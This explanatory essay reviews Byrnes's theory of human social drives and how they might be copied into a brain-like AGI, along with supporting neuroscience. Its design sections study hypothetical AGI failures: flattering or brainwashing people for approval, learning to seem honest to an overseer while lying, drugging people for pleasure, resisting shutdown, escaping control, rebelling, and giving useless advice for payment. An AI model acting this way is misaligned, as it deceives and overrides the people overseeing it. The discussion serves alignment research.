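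A person's own physiological arousal sets how strongly they react to someone else's feelings. It jumps briefly when they recognise who they are looking at. A neighbour and a boss may both count as friends, but dealings with the boss feel more important, so her moods matter more.

Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams and gives no formula. As a simplification that isn't his, the signals can be multiplied together:

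reward = g × a × f × p

Here g is 1 if the social attention reflex is active and 0 if it isn't, a is arousal from 0 to 1, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and p is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to +1. Suppose a close friend looks rather unhappy, with arousal at 0.9, friendship at 0.8 and pleasure at −0.5:

1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.36

The sight is unpleasant, so the person has a reason to help. If the unhappy person is an enemy, with f at −0.6, the reward becomes

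1 × 0.9 × (−0.6) × (−0.5) = +0.27

and the same unhappy face is enjoyable. If the friend barely registers and arousal is only 0.2, the first result shrinks to −0.08. If the reflex doesn't fire at all, perhaps because the person thinks of the other as a kind of machine, the reward is zero.

Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed. The product leaves out at least this effect, because in it arousal can only strengthen a reaction that is already there. He also warns that words like "pleasure" correspond only loosely to signals in the brainstem.

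The friend-or-enemy signal is the least explained. Byrnes suggests that we gradually come to see someone as a friend if thinking about them tends to feel good. Someone can start to seem pleasant for reasons unrelated to friendship, such as bringing food to a hungry child, so this isn't circular even though friendship is also supposed to explain why we feel good about people. He expects many other innate circuits to contribute but doesn't specify them. A programmer who wanted to copy the circuit would have to fill this gap, because the sign of the whole reward depends on the friend-or-enemy signal.

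As with spiders, predictors can extend the result to people who aren't present. A person can then want Zoe to be well while she is in another country, and get a real reward from hearing that she is well.

### How the same circuit produces a wish to be liked

Byrnes thinks the compassion and spite circuit produces the wish to be liked without an extra mechanism. One might seem necessary because compassion only requires a person's brain to know that Zoe feels good, while wanting to be liked would apparently also require it to know that she feels good about that person.

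The circuit reacts most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or comes up and says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about us. Suppose Zoe is a friend (0.8) and seems fairly pleased (0.5). If she meets our eye and our arousal is 0.9, the reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If we notice her chatting to somebody else across the room and our arousal is 0.2, the reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. If both happen equally often, eye contact supplies about 82% of the reward. The learning algorithm will therefore mostly attach desire to the idea of Zoe being pleased while she thinks about us.

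In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four groups according to whether the other person is a friend and whom that person is thinking about.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to think well of oneself |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

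These four names describe different kinds of occasions on which the same circuit fires, so Byrnes doesn't expect to find four separate groups of neurons. How often each kind of occasion arises would help determine whether a person becomes more compassionate or more eager for approval.

The explanation is simple, but the circuit doesn't detect what Zoe is pleased about. If she has just won a prize and is smiling at everyone, anyone she looks at gets the same reward as if she admired them. Byrnes's explanation therefore works only if Zoe's feelings when she looks at someone are about that person often enough for the value function to learn the right desire. That seems likely in ordinary life, but an artificial agent that could arrange for people to be cheerful whenever they looked at it might learn a slightly different desire.

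Byrnes used to think that people cared most about being liked by those they liked. He now thinks it depends on how important an encounter feels, as the formula's arousal term would suggest, so a boss's praise can matter a great deal to an employee who is only mildly fond of her. Importance here has to mean how strongly the body reacts, since in an older example Byrnes says he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do far more for him.

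That example was part of an argument that the wish is innate. Byrnes adds that children want admiration from a very early age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. He also notes that the wish varies in strength from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does, and seems to be missing in some psychopaths. If people learned it as a strategy, he would expect nearly everyone to have it, just as nearly everyone scratches an itch with their fingernails. These are reasonable grounds to look for an innate drive, but they would fit a dedicated drive for admiration at least as well as a by-product of compassion.

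Other drives could use the same parts. If the predictor detects fear or submission instead of pleasure, a similar circuit rewards a person for being feared, which Byrnes thinks may explain why some people seek dominance for its own sake. He noticed that this version could misfire, because someone might enjoy watching a friend give in to a bully who was threatening them both. He suggests blocking the reward whenever the person who would receive it is also afraid.

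### Envy, admiration and mercy

A commenter on *Social drives 1* thought the account was good but listed feelings that it didn't seem to cover. People sometimes envy a friend who wins an award, even though the formula makes a friend's pleasure rewarding. They also admire their rivals, and soldiers can feel compassion for a wounded enemy they still mean to defeat.

Byrnes replied that he no longer considers envy a social instinct, though his earlier post on symbol grounding had used it as an example of one. If Sally has a juice box and you don't, watching her drink reminds you of something you want and can't have. You would feel the same frustration if you opened your lunch bag and found no juice because of a global shortage. When Sally is the reminder, you come to associate her with the bad feeling, which may push you towards seeing her as an enemy.

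To explain how we can admire an enemy or show one mercy, Byrnes proposed that the friend-or-enemy signal can change from one second to the next, depending on which aspect of the person we are thinking about. His example is a sentence that condemns Genghis Khan for killing so many people and then concedes that he was a talented leader. Byrnes thinks the signal switches from enemy to friend halfway through. A soldier who notices an enemy's wound could likewise see the enemy as a fellow human being for a moment, then as an opponent again.

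The commenter said Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" as he went, and couldn't tell whether the answers came from one consistent model. He proposed tests, including one that would record brow and cheek muscle activity while people switched between admiring and condemning the same person. Byrnes replied that he knew the danger of making up explanations afterwards and that much of his answer had been early brainstorming. He doubted the tests would be useful, because he could too easily explain either result. For example, if a friendly and an angry expression seemed to occur together, the signals behind them might just have switched too fast to see.

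He accordingly expresses much less confidence in the circuit than in the detectors and predictors. He calls his specific examples of social instincts "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best", though he hopes they are on the right track. The rapidly changing friend-or-enemy signal is probably the weakest part. If an observer can infer its value only from whether someone feels compassion or spite, some value will fit any reaction to anybody. To test the circuit, researchers would need to find the signal in the brain and measure it independently of the feelings it is supposed to explain.

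## Which human social drives to copy into an artificial agent, and how

A programmer wouldn't want to copy all of the compassion and spite circuit, even if it works as Byrnes describes, because it would account for human cruelty as well as kindness. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) is Byrnes's fullest attempt to work out what should go into a machine. He says many of its ideas are new to him and badly need scrutiny.

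Byrnes starts from human drives because he thinks that if people can bring about a good future, an AGI sufficiently like them probably can too. If people can't, then the programmers can't secure one whatever they do. This argument doesn't establish how similar the AGI must be to people. Human drives have only operated in people who grow up in a human body and culture, at human speed, and Byrnes warns that the same drives could produce different behaviour in an AGI. He also sees no reason to give it teenage angst or bloodlust.

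### Four drives, two of them unwanted

Of the circuit's four drives, Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be happy, and Approval Reward makes people want their friends to think well of them. The other two are the hostile versions. Schadenfreude Reward makes people enjoy an enemy's misery, and Provocation Reward makes them want to pick fights.

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) traces much of social life to Approval Reward. Its most direct effect is to make people want credit and fear blame. At best this makes them helpful, and at worst it makes them sugar-coat bad news or pretend not to have noticed a problem. Approval Reward also makes people want to be admired in general, and to live by the standards of those they admire. For example, a 13-year-old will copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Byrnes thinks most self-styled rebels do the same, taking their standards from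 a different crowd or from film characters.

Some writers, including Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, think prestige is the hidden goal behind much of this behaviour. On that view, someone who brings Zoe good news does it to make her like them more later. Byrnes thinks Zoe's happiness at the news is itself the reward, and that her liking them more is a side effect. In 2025 he called the dispute minor because both accounts predict nearly the same behaviour in people. In an AGI the difference could be enormous, since an agent that wanted future prestige might brainwash people into adoring it.

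Byrnes would leave out the two hostile drives. If a programmer fixed the circuit's friend-or-enemy signal at a positive value, neither drive would activate. He isn't worried that an AGI without spite would let bullies win, because it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims. He is more worried that leaving out a major emotion might interfere with the AGI's ability to read other people's emotions, because it would read them using concepts learned from its own. Programmers might have to keep spite at a very low level, or only during training, unless they found another way to supply the concept of spite.

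A commenter suspected that the friendly and hostile halves can't be separated, because whatever produces allies also produces adversaries, and that a more capable system would resist the separation more. Byrnes's circuit doesn't require this, since the friend-or-enemy signal would be a number in the source code. But fixing that number at the friendly value would remove only the enjoyment of harm. An agent devoted to its friends could still conclude that somebody was in its friends' way and treat that person much like an enemy.

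Leaving out spite could also weaken the enforcement of rules, which designers want. Byrnes explained punishing rule-breakers as another way to win approval, since a person who attacks dishonesty shows their friends that they value honesty. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that this works only if everyone already expects people to punish what they dislike, so approval could sustain the practice but couldn't start it.

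Byrnes accepted the point and proposed a two-step explanation. In his example of the first step, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will pick only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain starts to treat her as an enemy (by a mechanism Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail), and Alice wants to punish her. In the second step, everyone notices that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, so anger becomes a way to display one's values. The first step depends on the hostile drives. An AGI without them might learn the second step by watching people, but it would be imitating the practice without its original motive.

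Play, loneliness, lust, love and the drive to be feared would also be left out. Byrnes attributes them to separate circuits and sees little use for them in making an AGI safe. He doesn't think the engineering behind companionate love differs in any interesting way from that behind sympathy and approval. But when a reader asked about this, he conceded that if an AGI ended up in charge of the future, anything missing from its values, including laughter, might be missing from the future too.

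### Why sympathy isn't enough

Sympathy Reward mostly produces consequentialist desires, meaning desires about how the world ends up. An agent with only this drive would want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, regardless of how that came about. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables and putting them on heroin drips. It might also kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical material arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

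Made-up numbers show why people's objections wouldn't stop it. Suppose the agent's reward each hour equals one woman's pleasure, on a scale from −1 to 1, and her ordinary life averages 0.4. If the agent ties her down and drugs her, she is horrified for an hour, at −1, and then feels 1 for as long as the drug works. Over 1,000 hours the totals are

ordinary life: 1,000 × 0.4 = 400

drip: −1 + 999 × 1 = 998

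The agent counts her refusal only as an hour of displeasure in the sum. It would also have reason to stop anyone from rescuing her or switching it off, as agents with almost any goal about the future do.

Byrnes doesn't know how to give a brain-like AGI a single aim as complicated as doing what people would want if they knew more. He has ideas for installing simpler aims, including ones about people's feelings, but these go wrong when an agent pursues them ruthlessly. For example, an AGI that wanted people to be immediately pleased with its answer would tell them something convincing, whether or not it was true. One that wanted them to be pleased in the long run might take over the world and brainwash them. He concludes that an AGI needs some honesty and helpfulness that it doesn't treat as means to an end, and looks to Approval Reward to supply them.

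### Imagined approval and pride

Approval Reward can fire when a person is alone. The same predictors that make someone afraid when they hear about a hidden spider also produce a real, though fainter, reward when they imagine a friend's approval. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans gets a little of this reward from wearing a pair alone, because they briefly imagine what their friends would think. Byrnes explains pride this way. He wouldn't be surprised if a typical person imagined such reactions 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He realized he was doing it when he wondered why he always wanted to reread one of his own posts after someone important to him had praised it, and decided that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. The 10,000 figure is a guess, and it is hard to check by introspection because the habit is so hard to notice.

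*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, December 2025) uses pride to explain how people carry out long plans. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor in 15 years has never experienced being one. The reward is also far away, and if a learner discounts by 0.1% a day, a reward of 100 in 15 years counts for only about 0.4 today. Byrnes therefore thinks something must motivate the student now, and that it is almost always real or imagined approval for being on the way to a medical career. Likewise, someone saving for a car gives up small pleasures but immediately gets a bigger one from telling friends about the plan, or imagining telling them.

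In this way, Approval Reward can produce desires about how the agent is acting now. Byrnes compares them to virtue ethics, which judges people by their character more than by the results of their actions. His clearest example is someone who cares how a cartoon character would judge their behaviour. The character doesn't exist and can't be brainwashed, so the only way to satisfy the desire is to behave in a way the character would admire. An agent with this sort of pride would have a reason not to drug people even if it expected them to enjoy the result.

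Approval Reward also has a consequentialist side, because people want to meet and impress real people in the future. An AGI with that desire could scheme to fulfill it. Byrnes finds the effects of approval harder to reason about than those of sympathy, and the combined effects of both even harder.

Pride also influences what people want to want. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If their friends admire walkers and look down on readers, they will probably think of walking as their real desire and reading as a bad habit, and use willpower to get out of the house. The reverse would happen if their friends were bookish. Byrnes's explanation is that when people think about themselves, they are usually thinking about how they look to others, so these thoughts feel good or bad depending on what their friends admire.

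An ordinary reinforcement learner would not judge its own desires the way people do. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would want to keep that desire, because losing it would mean curing less cancer. People are often glad when their values change as they grow up, and Byrnes thinks this is because their friends admire such growth. He doesn't expect anything similar in a brain-like AGI unless programmers write it into the reward function. Byrnes thinks that if a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would only learn to want to be noticed following them.

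Readers of *6 reasons* worried that an agent could cheat this internal judge. One reported doing so by replacing the vague person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts that had never made them proud before. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but an AGI able to rewrite its own code would find this trick much easier. Another reader pointed out that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and an AGI might regard people the same way. Byrnes said he had "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI", but no proof that it couldn't.

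It is also hard to choose how strong the drives should be. In Byrnes's theory, the same circuit produces both sympathy and the drive for approval, so he had to explain why one reader reported wanting very much to be liked but feeling almost no concern for others. Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel sympathy without noticing it, or might find it so painful that they had learned not to trigger it, much as a person might pick up one piece of litter in a park but go elsewhere if rubbish covered the ground. The second explanation implies that strengthening an AGI's sympathy wouldn't reliably make it kinder, because past some point it might avoid thinking about people who suffer.

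### Two routes to a virtue

Approval Reward doesn't determine what an agent will be proud of. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might come to take pride in knowing about wine. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs. When he talks about wine they are pleased with him, which rewards him, and he later gets some of the same reward by imagining their reaction. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine, and this gradually becomes part of how he sees himself. Byrnes regards these as two ends of a spectrum.

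For an AGI, the person-first route seems easier to control, since programmers could choose whose approval it cares about. Suppose they choose a man called Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh can reward only what he believes to be honest, and Byrnes fears that the AGI would learn to seem honest to him. Three kinds of answer show the problem:

| Answer | Is it honest? | Does it seem honest to Hugh? | Hugh's approval |
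|---|---|---|---|
| True and believable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False but believable | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True but hard to believe | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that predicts approval by weighting each property will fit these invented cases perfectly with a weight of 1 on seeming honest and 0 on being honest. Even if Hugh sometimes caught the false answers, the weights would stay the same, because those answers would no longer seem honest to him. An AGI trained this way would have an ordinary drive for status and would lie and cheat to get approval.

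Programmers could try to stop the relevant learning early, while the AGI is still winning approval honestly. Byrnes calls this "under-sculpting", or leaving desires only loosely fitted to the reward. He doubts it would work here, because how an answer comes across to Hugh affects what he does next. A system that learns by prediction will therefore probably learn the concept of seeming honest before that of being honest.

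Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, even though it appears to require that the AGI already want what its designers want. He proposes starting with something easier to install, a dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding. Any capable agent will try to reduce its confusion, so this drive is no safeguard by itself. But Byrnes thinks that in some people it develops into pride in being honest and clear with others. This is how he explains his own scrupulousness about honesty and his urge to share whatever he has figured out.

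One way this could happen is through admiration. If Bob finds wine exciting, anyone he hears talking about it becomes exciting to him too, and he starts to admire them. He then imagines them approving of his interest and feels proud of it.

The other way is to confuse one's own feelings with someone else's. Byrnes knows an 8-year-old who begs him to watch a video-game boss being beaten, and who beams afterwards even though Byrnes has told him bluntly that he doesn't care. The boy reacts to his own excitement as if it were his audience's. Byrnes used to attribute this to a false belief that other people share one's tastes, but he now leans towards explaining it as some "cross-talk" between thoughts. If that is right, the effect is more likely to last in a clever AGI, because such an AGI would soon correct a false belief.

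This part of the proposal needs more support. When Millidge suggested that sympathy could come from overlapping thoughts about oneself and others, Byrnes replied that learning would separate them. The boy's cross-talk seems open to the same objection, especially since Byrnes says that children share their special interests less indiscriminately as they learn what other people care about. Byrnes says he is still quite uncertain about the mechanism and considers the question very important.

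Byrnes's evidence that curiosity leads to honesty comes mainly from introspection. He reports that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident he's right. A commenter suggested that such confidence may include an expectation that his peers will eventually agree, in which case he would still be motivated by approval. Byrnes also admits that he may like the idea of an AGI with his own temperament because it feels familiar.

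### What the programmers would have to build

To give an AGI these drives, programmers would have to ensure that it has concepts of human emotions that its fixed reward code can read, that it uses those concepts when it thinks about people, and that those thoughts trigger the rewards.

Byrnes considers three ways to get readable concepts. In the first, which follows his account of the brain, the AGI would have its own emotions, and a predictor would learn to recognise its concepts of them. In the second, the AGI would watch a lot of video of people and form its own concepts for predicting what they do. Programmers would then find and label the emotion concepts with interpretability tools, which are used to find meaning in a network's internal activity. In the third, programmers would write the concepts by hand. He thinks this misunderstands the task, because emotions are easy to list, but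 the connections between each emotion and everything people see, hear and talk about have to be learned.

Byrnes leans towards interpretability, with reservations. The labels could go out of date as the AGI learned more, but an AGI that kept updating them might learn to exploit their errors. He also suspects that the desire-first route may require an AGI that has human-like emotions itself, which would favour the biological approach. All three approaches would benefit from a detailed working model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has. He thinks a complete wiring diagram of a human brain might make such a model possible, but only after an enormous amount of interpretation.

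For the second requirement, Byrnes's only plan is to copy the way the brain makes people attend to each other. Existing machine-learning software can detect human faces and speech, and these detectors could direct the AGI's attention to whoever was present. The AGI should probably also find paying attention to people somewhat rewarding in itself, as most people do. The detectors in human brains also respond to cute animals, but Byrnes would tune the AGI's to people and rely on people's own wish to see animals treated well. Animals would then get only as much protection as people chose to give them. Making the AGI think about a person's feelings at the right moment is less certain, because it depends on the brain mechanism Byrnes is less confident about.

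The third requirement is interaction with live people who can judge the AGI. An AGI could develop sympathy by watching videos, but not a wish for approval, because the people in the videos aren't thinking about it. Byrnes suggests ordinary conversation, in which someone asks the AGI to solve a problem and says "great!" when it does, but he admits this is a guess. Programmers could use video classifiers to choose whom the AGI admires.

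He hasn't worked out how much conversation this would take. Human children get years of conversation at the speed they think. An AGI that thought 100 times faster than a person would experience a one-minute wait for a reply as 100 minutes, so live contact would make up a much smaller part of its mental life.

The plan also brings back the danger of the person-first route, since an AGI that wants approval from real people has a motive to flatter them. Byrnes keeps real approval in the design because the AGI needs someone to share its insights with, and because caring what people think can support respect for democratic fairness, for example. He hopes to balance the motives but doesn't know what the balance should be.

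### What the finished AGI should want

Byrnes chooses among possible motivations for an AGI with an emergency in mind. He assumes that researchers have already built a powerful brain-like AGI, know it is ruthless, and ask him what code to write instead. In this scenario, training takes little computing power, other groups will build the same thing within a year or two, perhaps within months, and attempts to pause AI development have failed. He thinks this would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

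A motivation therefore has to meet three requirements. Programmers must be able to install it, it must help protect the world from somebody else's ruthless superintelligence within months, and the people in charge must be willing to use it. He compares four candidates.

| The AGI wants to | Can programmers install it? | Would it protect the world in time? | Would people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
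| Work out the truth about the situation and tell people | Perhaps, by the desire-first route | Only if people believe it and act | Yes |
| Solve one bounded problem | No easier than the adviser | Byrnes knows of no problem that would be enough | Not if the solution were drastic or illegal |
| Protect the world by itself | Harder than the adviser | Yes, if competent | Perhaps, if they don't foresee a takeover |
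| Help people with whatever they are doing | It would tend towards flattery | Only if the right people used it | Byrnes doesn't assess this |

The first is Byrnes's tentative favourite, which he nicknames the "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to books and websites, think about how to defend the world against a future superintelligence, and discuss the options with people. Byrnes often criticises plans to have AI solve AI safety, but he makes an exception here because people would have to work out how to make the adviser honest before building it, and because it would spend most of its time on defence and strategy.

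Byrnes expects the plan to fail if the truth is unwelcome. He believes that protecting the world will require something drastic, and people might not believe an AGI that told them so. The AGI could earn credibility by making accurate forecasts or proving theorems. Being very persuasive would also help, but it would be dangerous if the AGI were wrong or dishonest. The AGI would also have to care about the future enough to do the job well, but not so much that it escaped to do the job itself. Byrnes thinks this is possible because some people seem to manage it.

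Confining an AGI to one problem would be less worrying if the right problem existed. Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it would leave the next company's AGI as dangerous as before. Some of Byrnes's colleagues suggest copying human brains into computers. He replies that this might require inventing, within two years at most, injectable nanobots that can scan trillions of synapses. He also doesn't know of any list of mathematical problems whose solution would lead to a safe superintelligence.

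The autonomous guardian would do what the adviser recommends without waiting for permission. Byrnes is confident that a competent one could prevent rival superintelligences, but its makers would be betting the whole future on its idea of goodness. He says people might build one anyway, because programmers who don't believe in the danger might happily make an AGI that "wants a great future" without expecting it to take control.

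Byrnes ranks a helpful assistant below the adviser, even though the assistant sounds like the most modest choice. An assistant that wanted people's approval now would flatter them, and it might brainwash them if it wanted their approval later. If it took pride in being helpful, it would probably adopt the common idea of helpfulness, in which it is rude to keep telling someone they are wrong. Most people would also use it for whatever they were already doing.

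These rankings depend heavily on the scenario. If rival AGIs were ten years away, or if training one took a data centre that governments could monitor, using a bounded AGI to cure cancer would look much more sensible, and there would be time to test an assistant before trusting it with anything important. Byrnes says the post is moot if its assumptions are wrong.

One commenter proposed doing without kindness. Drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, they argued that a sufficiently risk-averse AGI would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on ruling the world, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied with an example in which an AGI can either rebel, with a 50% chance of success, or give honest advice on stopping a rival superintelligence, with a chance X that the advice is accepted and works. If the option it chooses fails, the AGI gets nothing and is destroyed. Since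 it would like ruling the world at least as much as a payment and survival, honest advice can't be the better choice unless X is above 50%. The AGI could also offer pleasing but useless advice and collect its payment before the disaster, which would appeal to a risk-averse agent because the gain is certain.

The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a flaw, but thought people could raise X to 99% or more by letting the AGI carry out its plans itself, and that every developer could adopt the approach cheaply. Byrnes answered that an AGI with that much freedom would have no need to rebel, because it could leave. He also disputed that the approach was cheap, since keeping AGIs under close control would mean giving up most of the money the AGIs could earn. The commenter still disagreed, arguing that a risk-averse AGI would care about people's offers however rich it became.

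### A convoluted design

Byrnes has doubts about his own favourite. He imagines someone who knows a lot about algorithms but nothing about people, designing an AGI that sincerely wants to find and share the truth. That person would never propose to label the AGI's concepts of human feelings, build pride on top of them, separately make the AGI enjoy resolving confusion, and rely on odd cross-talk between the two systems to produce honesty. Byrnes calls this a "crazy and convoluted solution", and a pessimistic voice in his post asks why anyone would expect it to survive new technology or the AGI's changes to itself.

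Byrnes's optimistic reply is that nobody would have thought of the idea without the human example, so there may be better ideas that nobody has noticed. He would like to find a general language for innate drives that would include this design as one simple case and make its strengths and weaknesses easy to see. He also suspects that an AGI could acquire a virtue by a third route, in which programmers inspect its thoughts and intervene directly, but he doesn't know what that would look like.

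For now he plans to study human personality. Some people care more about the truth than about pleasing their listeners, and he wants to know which settings of their innate drives make them that way. He thinks genes explain a large part of the variation and compares them to an AGI's source code. A reader who had looked into the same question warned him that little research connected personality with genes or the brain, and that he might have to start almost from scratch.

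## Whether the human brain has such a social reward system

A programmer who copies human sympathy and the wish for approval into an AGI assumes that people have innate drives of roughly this kind. Byrnes proposed his compassion and spite circuit based on behaviour, introspection and general neuroscience, and nobody has found it in a brain. Biologists have, however, studied several of the things it depends on, such as how newborns pick out faces, why isolated animals seek company and why rats help each other. Many of their results fit the circuit, but a result tests it only if the opposite result would have counted against it and rival theories predict something different.

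### Newborns and faces

Byrnes's circuit begins with crude innate detectors for other people. In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) moved patterns in front of 40 babies who had never seen a real face and whose median age was 9 minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a drawing of a face than to follow a scrambled version of it or a blank.

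Most psychologists ignored the result, because one-month-olds showed no preference for faces and it seemed odd that babies would lose an ability they were born with. In *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, Morton and Johnson (1991) describe a replication with 24 newborns about 37 minutes old. The experimenter moved each pattern slowly along an arc without knowing which one it was. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48°, the scrambled face for 40° and the blank for 21°. The presence of features therefore affected tracking more than their arrangement did.

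Morton and Johnson also confirmed the gap at one month. When they measured how long babies looked at still pictures, 14 five-week-olds showed no preference, while 15 ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. They concluded that babies have two separate mechanisms. Conspec, present at birth, turns the baby towards anything arranged like a face. Conlern learns what people look like and doesn't influence where babies look until about two months. In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues found that during the second month babies stop following faces further than other patterns, as if Conspec's influence on their gaze were fading before Conlern began to guide it.

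*The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) reviews the work on chicks that led to the theory. Chicks raised in the dark prefer to approach a stuffed hen over a jumbled one as long as its head and neck are arranged correctly, and the head of another bird species attracts them just as well. Damage to one region of the forebrain severely impairs a chick's learned attachment to a rotating red box but barely affects its attachment to a stuffed hen. Byrnes's sketch of imprinting in goslings is right at least in having the same two parts.

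The chick research doesn't support Byrnes's account of how the two parts interact. In his sketch, the detector sends the learner a training signal whenever it fires. Johnson and colleagues think the evidence is consistent with a simpler arrangement, in which the detector makes the chick look at hens and the learner learns about whatever the chick is looking at. The short-term predictors in Byrnes's theory need a training signal, and neither the chick studies nor the baby studies show that a face detector provides one.

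Conspec may not be specific to faces. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes an experiment in which newborns preferred patterns with more elements in the upper half, whether or not they looked like faces. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, this preference for top-heavy shapes disappears by three months, while the preference for faces remains. Byrnes could accept this, since he expects innate detectors to be crude and most of the top-heavy things near a baby are people. It is harder for him to accommodate the finding in *Face detection mechanisms* that newly hatched tortoises also prefer face-like patterns, because tortoises live alone and never meet their parents. The bias may therefore be older than social life, in which case evolution would have had to connect it to social drives later.

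### Where a monkey's brain detects faces

Byrnes would look for the face detector in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes, though he isn't certain it is there. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) recorded from 605 neurons in the upper layers of this region. Of these, 216 responded to pictures, and they responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval. Many researchers took such results as evidence of a fast route from the retina to the midbrain that bypasses the visual cortex.

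Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, tested whether the route bypasses the cortex. They showed two adult macaques 150 images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects, matched for contrast, size and fineness of detail. Across 222 neurons in the superior colliculus, a preference for faces appeared within 50 milliseconds, whereas face areas in the cortex usually take 80 to 100. They then injected a drug to silence the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. In the 114 neurons they recorded before and during this treatment, the response to faces disappeared, along with nearly all other responses to pictures.

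This is a problem for Byrnes, who thinks the brainstem has its own detectors because the genome can't wire a reaction to signals from the visual cortex. If the monkey's detector gets its input from the visual cortex, the genome must be able to use cortical signals. It might use those from the earliest visual area, where neurons respond to simple edges at particular places and angles. Yu and colleagues simulated such neurons, and the simulation distinguished faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy, close to that of the midbrain neurons' first response. But they fitted the simulation's final step to labelled pictures, so the result shows only that these neurons' signals contain the information needed to detect faces. An adult monkey's brain could have learned to use it.

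The experiment also can't show what newborns do. Silencing the relay eliminated almost every visual response, so the adult midbrain may need input from the cortex to respond to pictures at all. Yu and colleagues suggest that a similar circuit at birth could explain why babies look at faces, but they studied only adults.

*Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, September 2026) reported two largely separate groups of neurons in that region, one with a fast preference for threatening faces and another with a slower preference for frightened ones. If newborn monkeys have these neurons too, a fixed circuit could get some information about another animal's feelings directly from its face. People would still need something like Byrnes's more elaborate mechanism for feelings they infer from a letter or a phone call.

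### Monkeys raised without seeing a face

The most direct way to test whether an animal needs experience to recognise faces is to raise it without letting it see any. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques that spent a year out of sight of other monkeys, with human carers who wore masks. Brain scans showed no face areas where the cortex normally has them, but did show areas for hands, bodies and scenes, so the deprivation had specifically affected face areas. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* (Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues, 2017) found that in monkeys raised normally, face areas emerge gradually over the first year.

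This agrees with Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch, and it counts against inborn face modules there. It doesn't directly test for a detector in the midbrain. The monkeys' behaviour is more relevant to that question, but the findings conflict. *Face processing in animal models* discusses Japanese macaques that had never seen a face but still preferred faces to other objects, and later became better at telling apart faces of whichever species they saw first. Arcaro and colleagues found no such preference in the monkeys they raised with masked carers, and concluded in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017) that looking at faces isn't innate.

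Research on human babies might explain the disagreement. If an innate bias controls the eyes for only a few weeks and then gives way to learning, a monkey tested many months later might not show it, especially if it had spent those months learning to watch hands. Researchers would have to follow face-deprived monkeys from birth to test this. The newborn studies make an innate bias towards face-like patterns likely, but no study has traced a connection from this bias to a reward.

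### A need for company in the hypothalamus

The evidence that the hypothalamus contains a social drive is much better. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days. They left out males, which tend to fight or mate when reunited. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together afterwards, and an hour of company was enough to make up for five days of isolation. All six strains showed this rebound to some extent, and the FVB strain showed it most.

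They then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, and found one group of neurons that was active while a mouse was alone and another that became active when it met its sister again. Food deprivation and physical restraint didn't activate either group. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided the chamber where this happened, which suggests that the neurons make isolation unpleasant. Silencing the neurons in isolated mice made the mice seek less contact at reunion. The reunion neurons had roughly the opposite effects. Most of them are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons.

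Mice seem to judge whether they have company mainly by touch. A mouse that could hear and smell its sisters through a perforated divider for three days sought as much contact afterwards as one that had lived alone. But when isolated mice ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, they sought less contact at the next reunion, while an unlined tunnel made no difference. In a related experiment, the cloth reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons that Liu and colleagues recorded, though they recorded only 15.

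The cloth tunnel illustrates the problem of specification gaming discussed earlier. The drive normally brings mice together, but it depends on a sensation that cloth can also provide. A designer who gave an AGI a similar drive would have to expect it to find a similar substitute for social contact.

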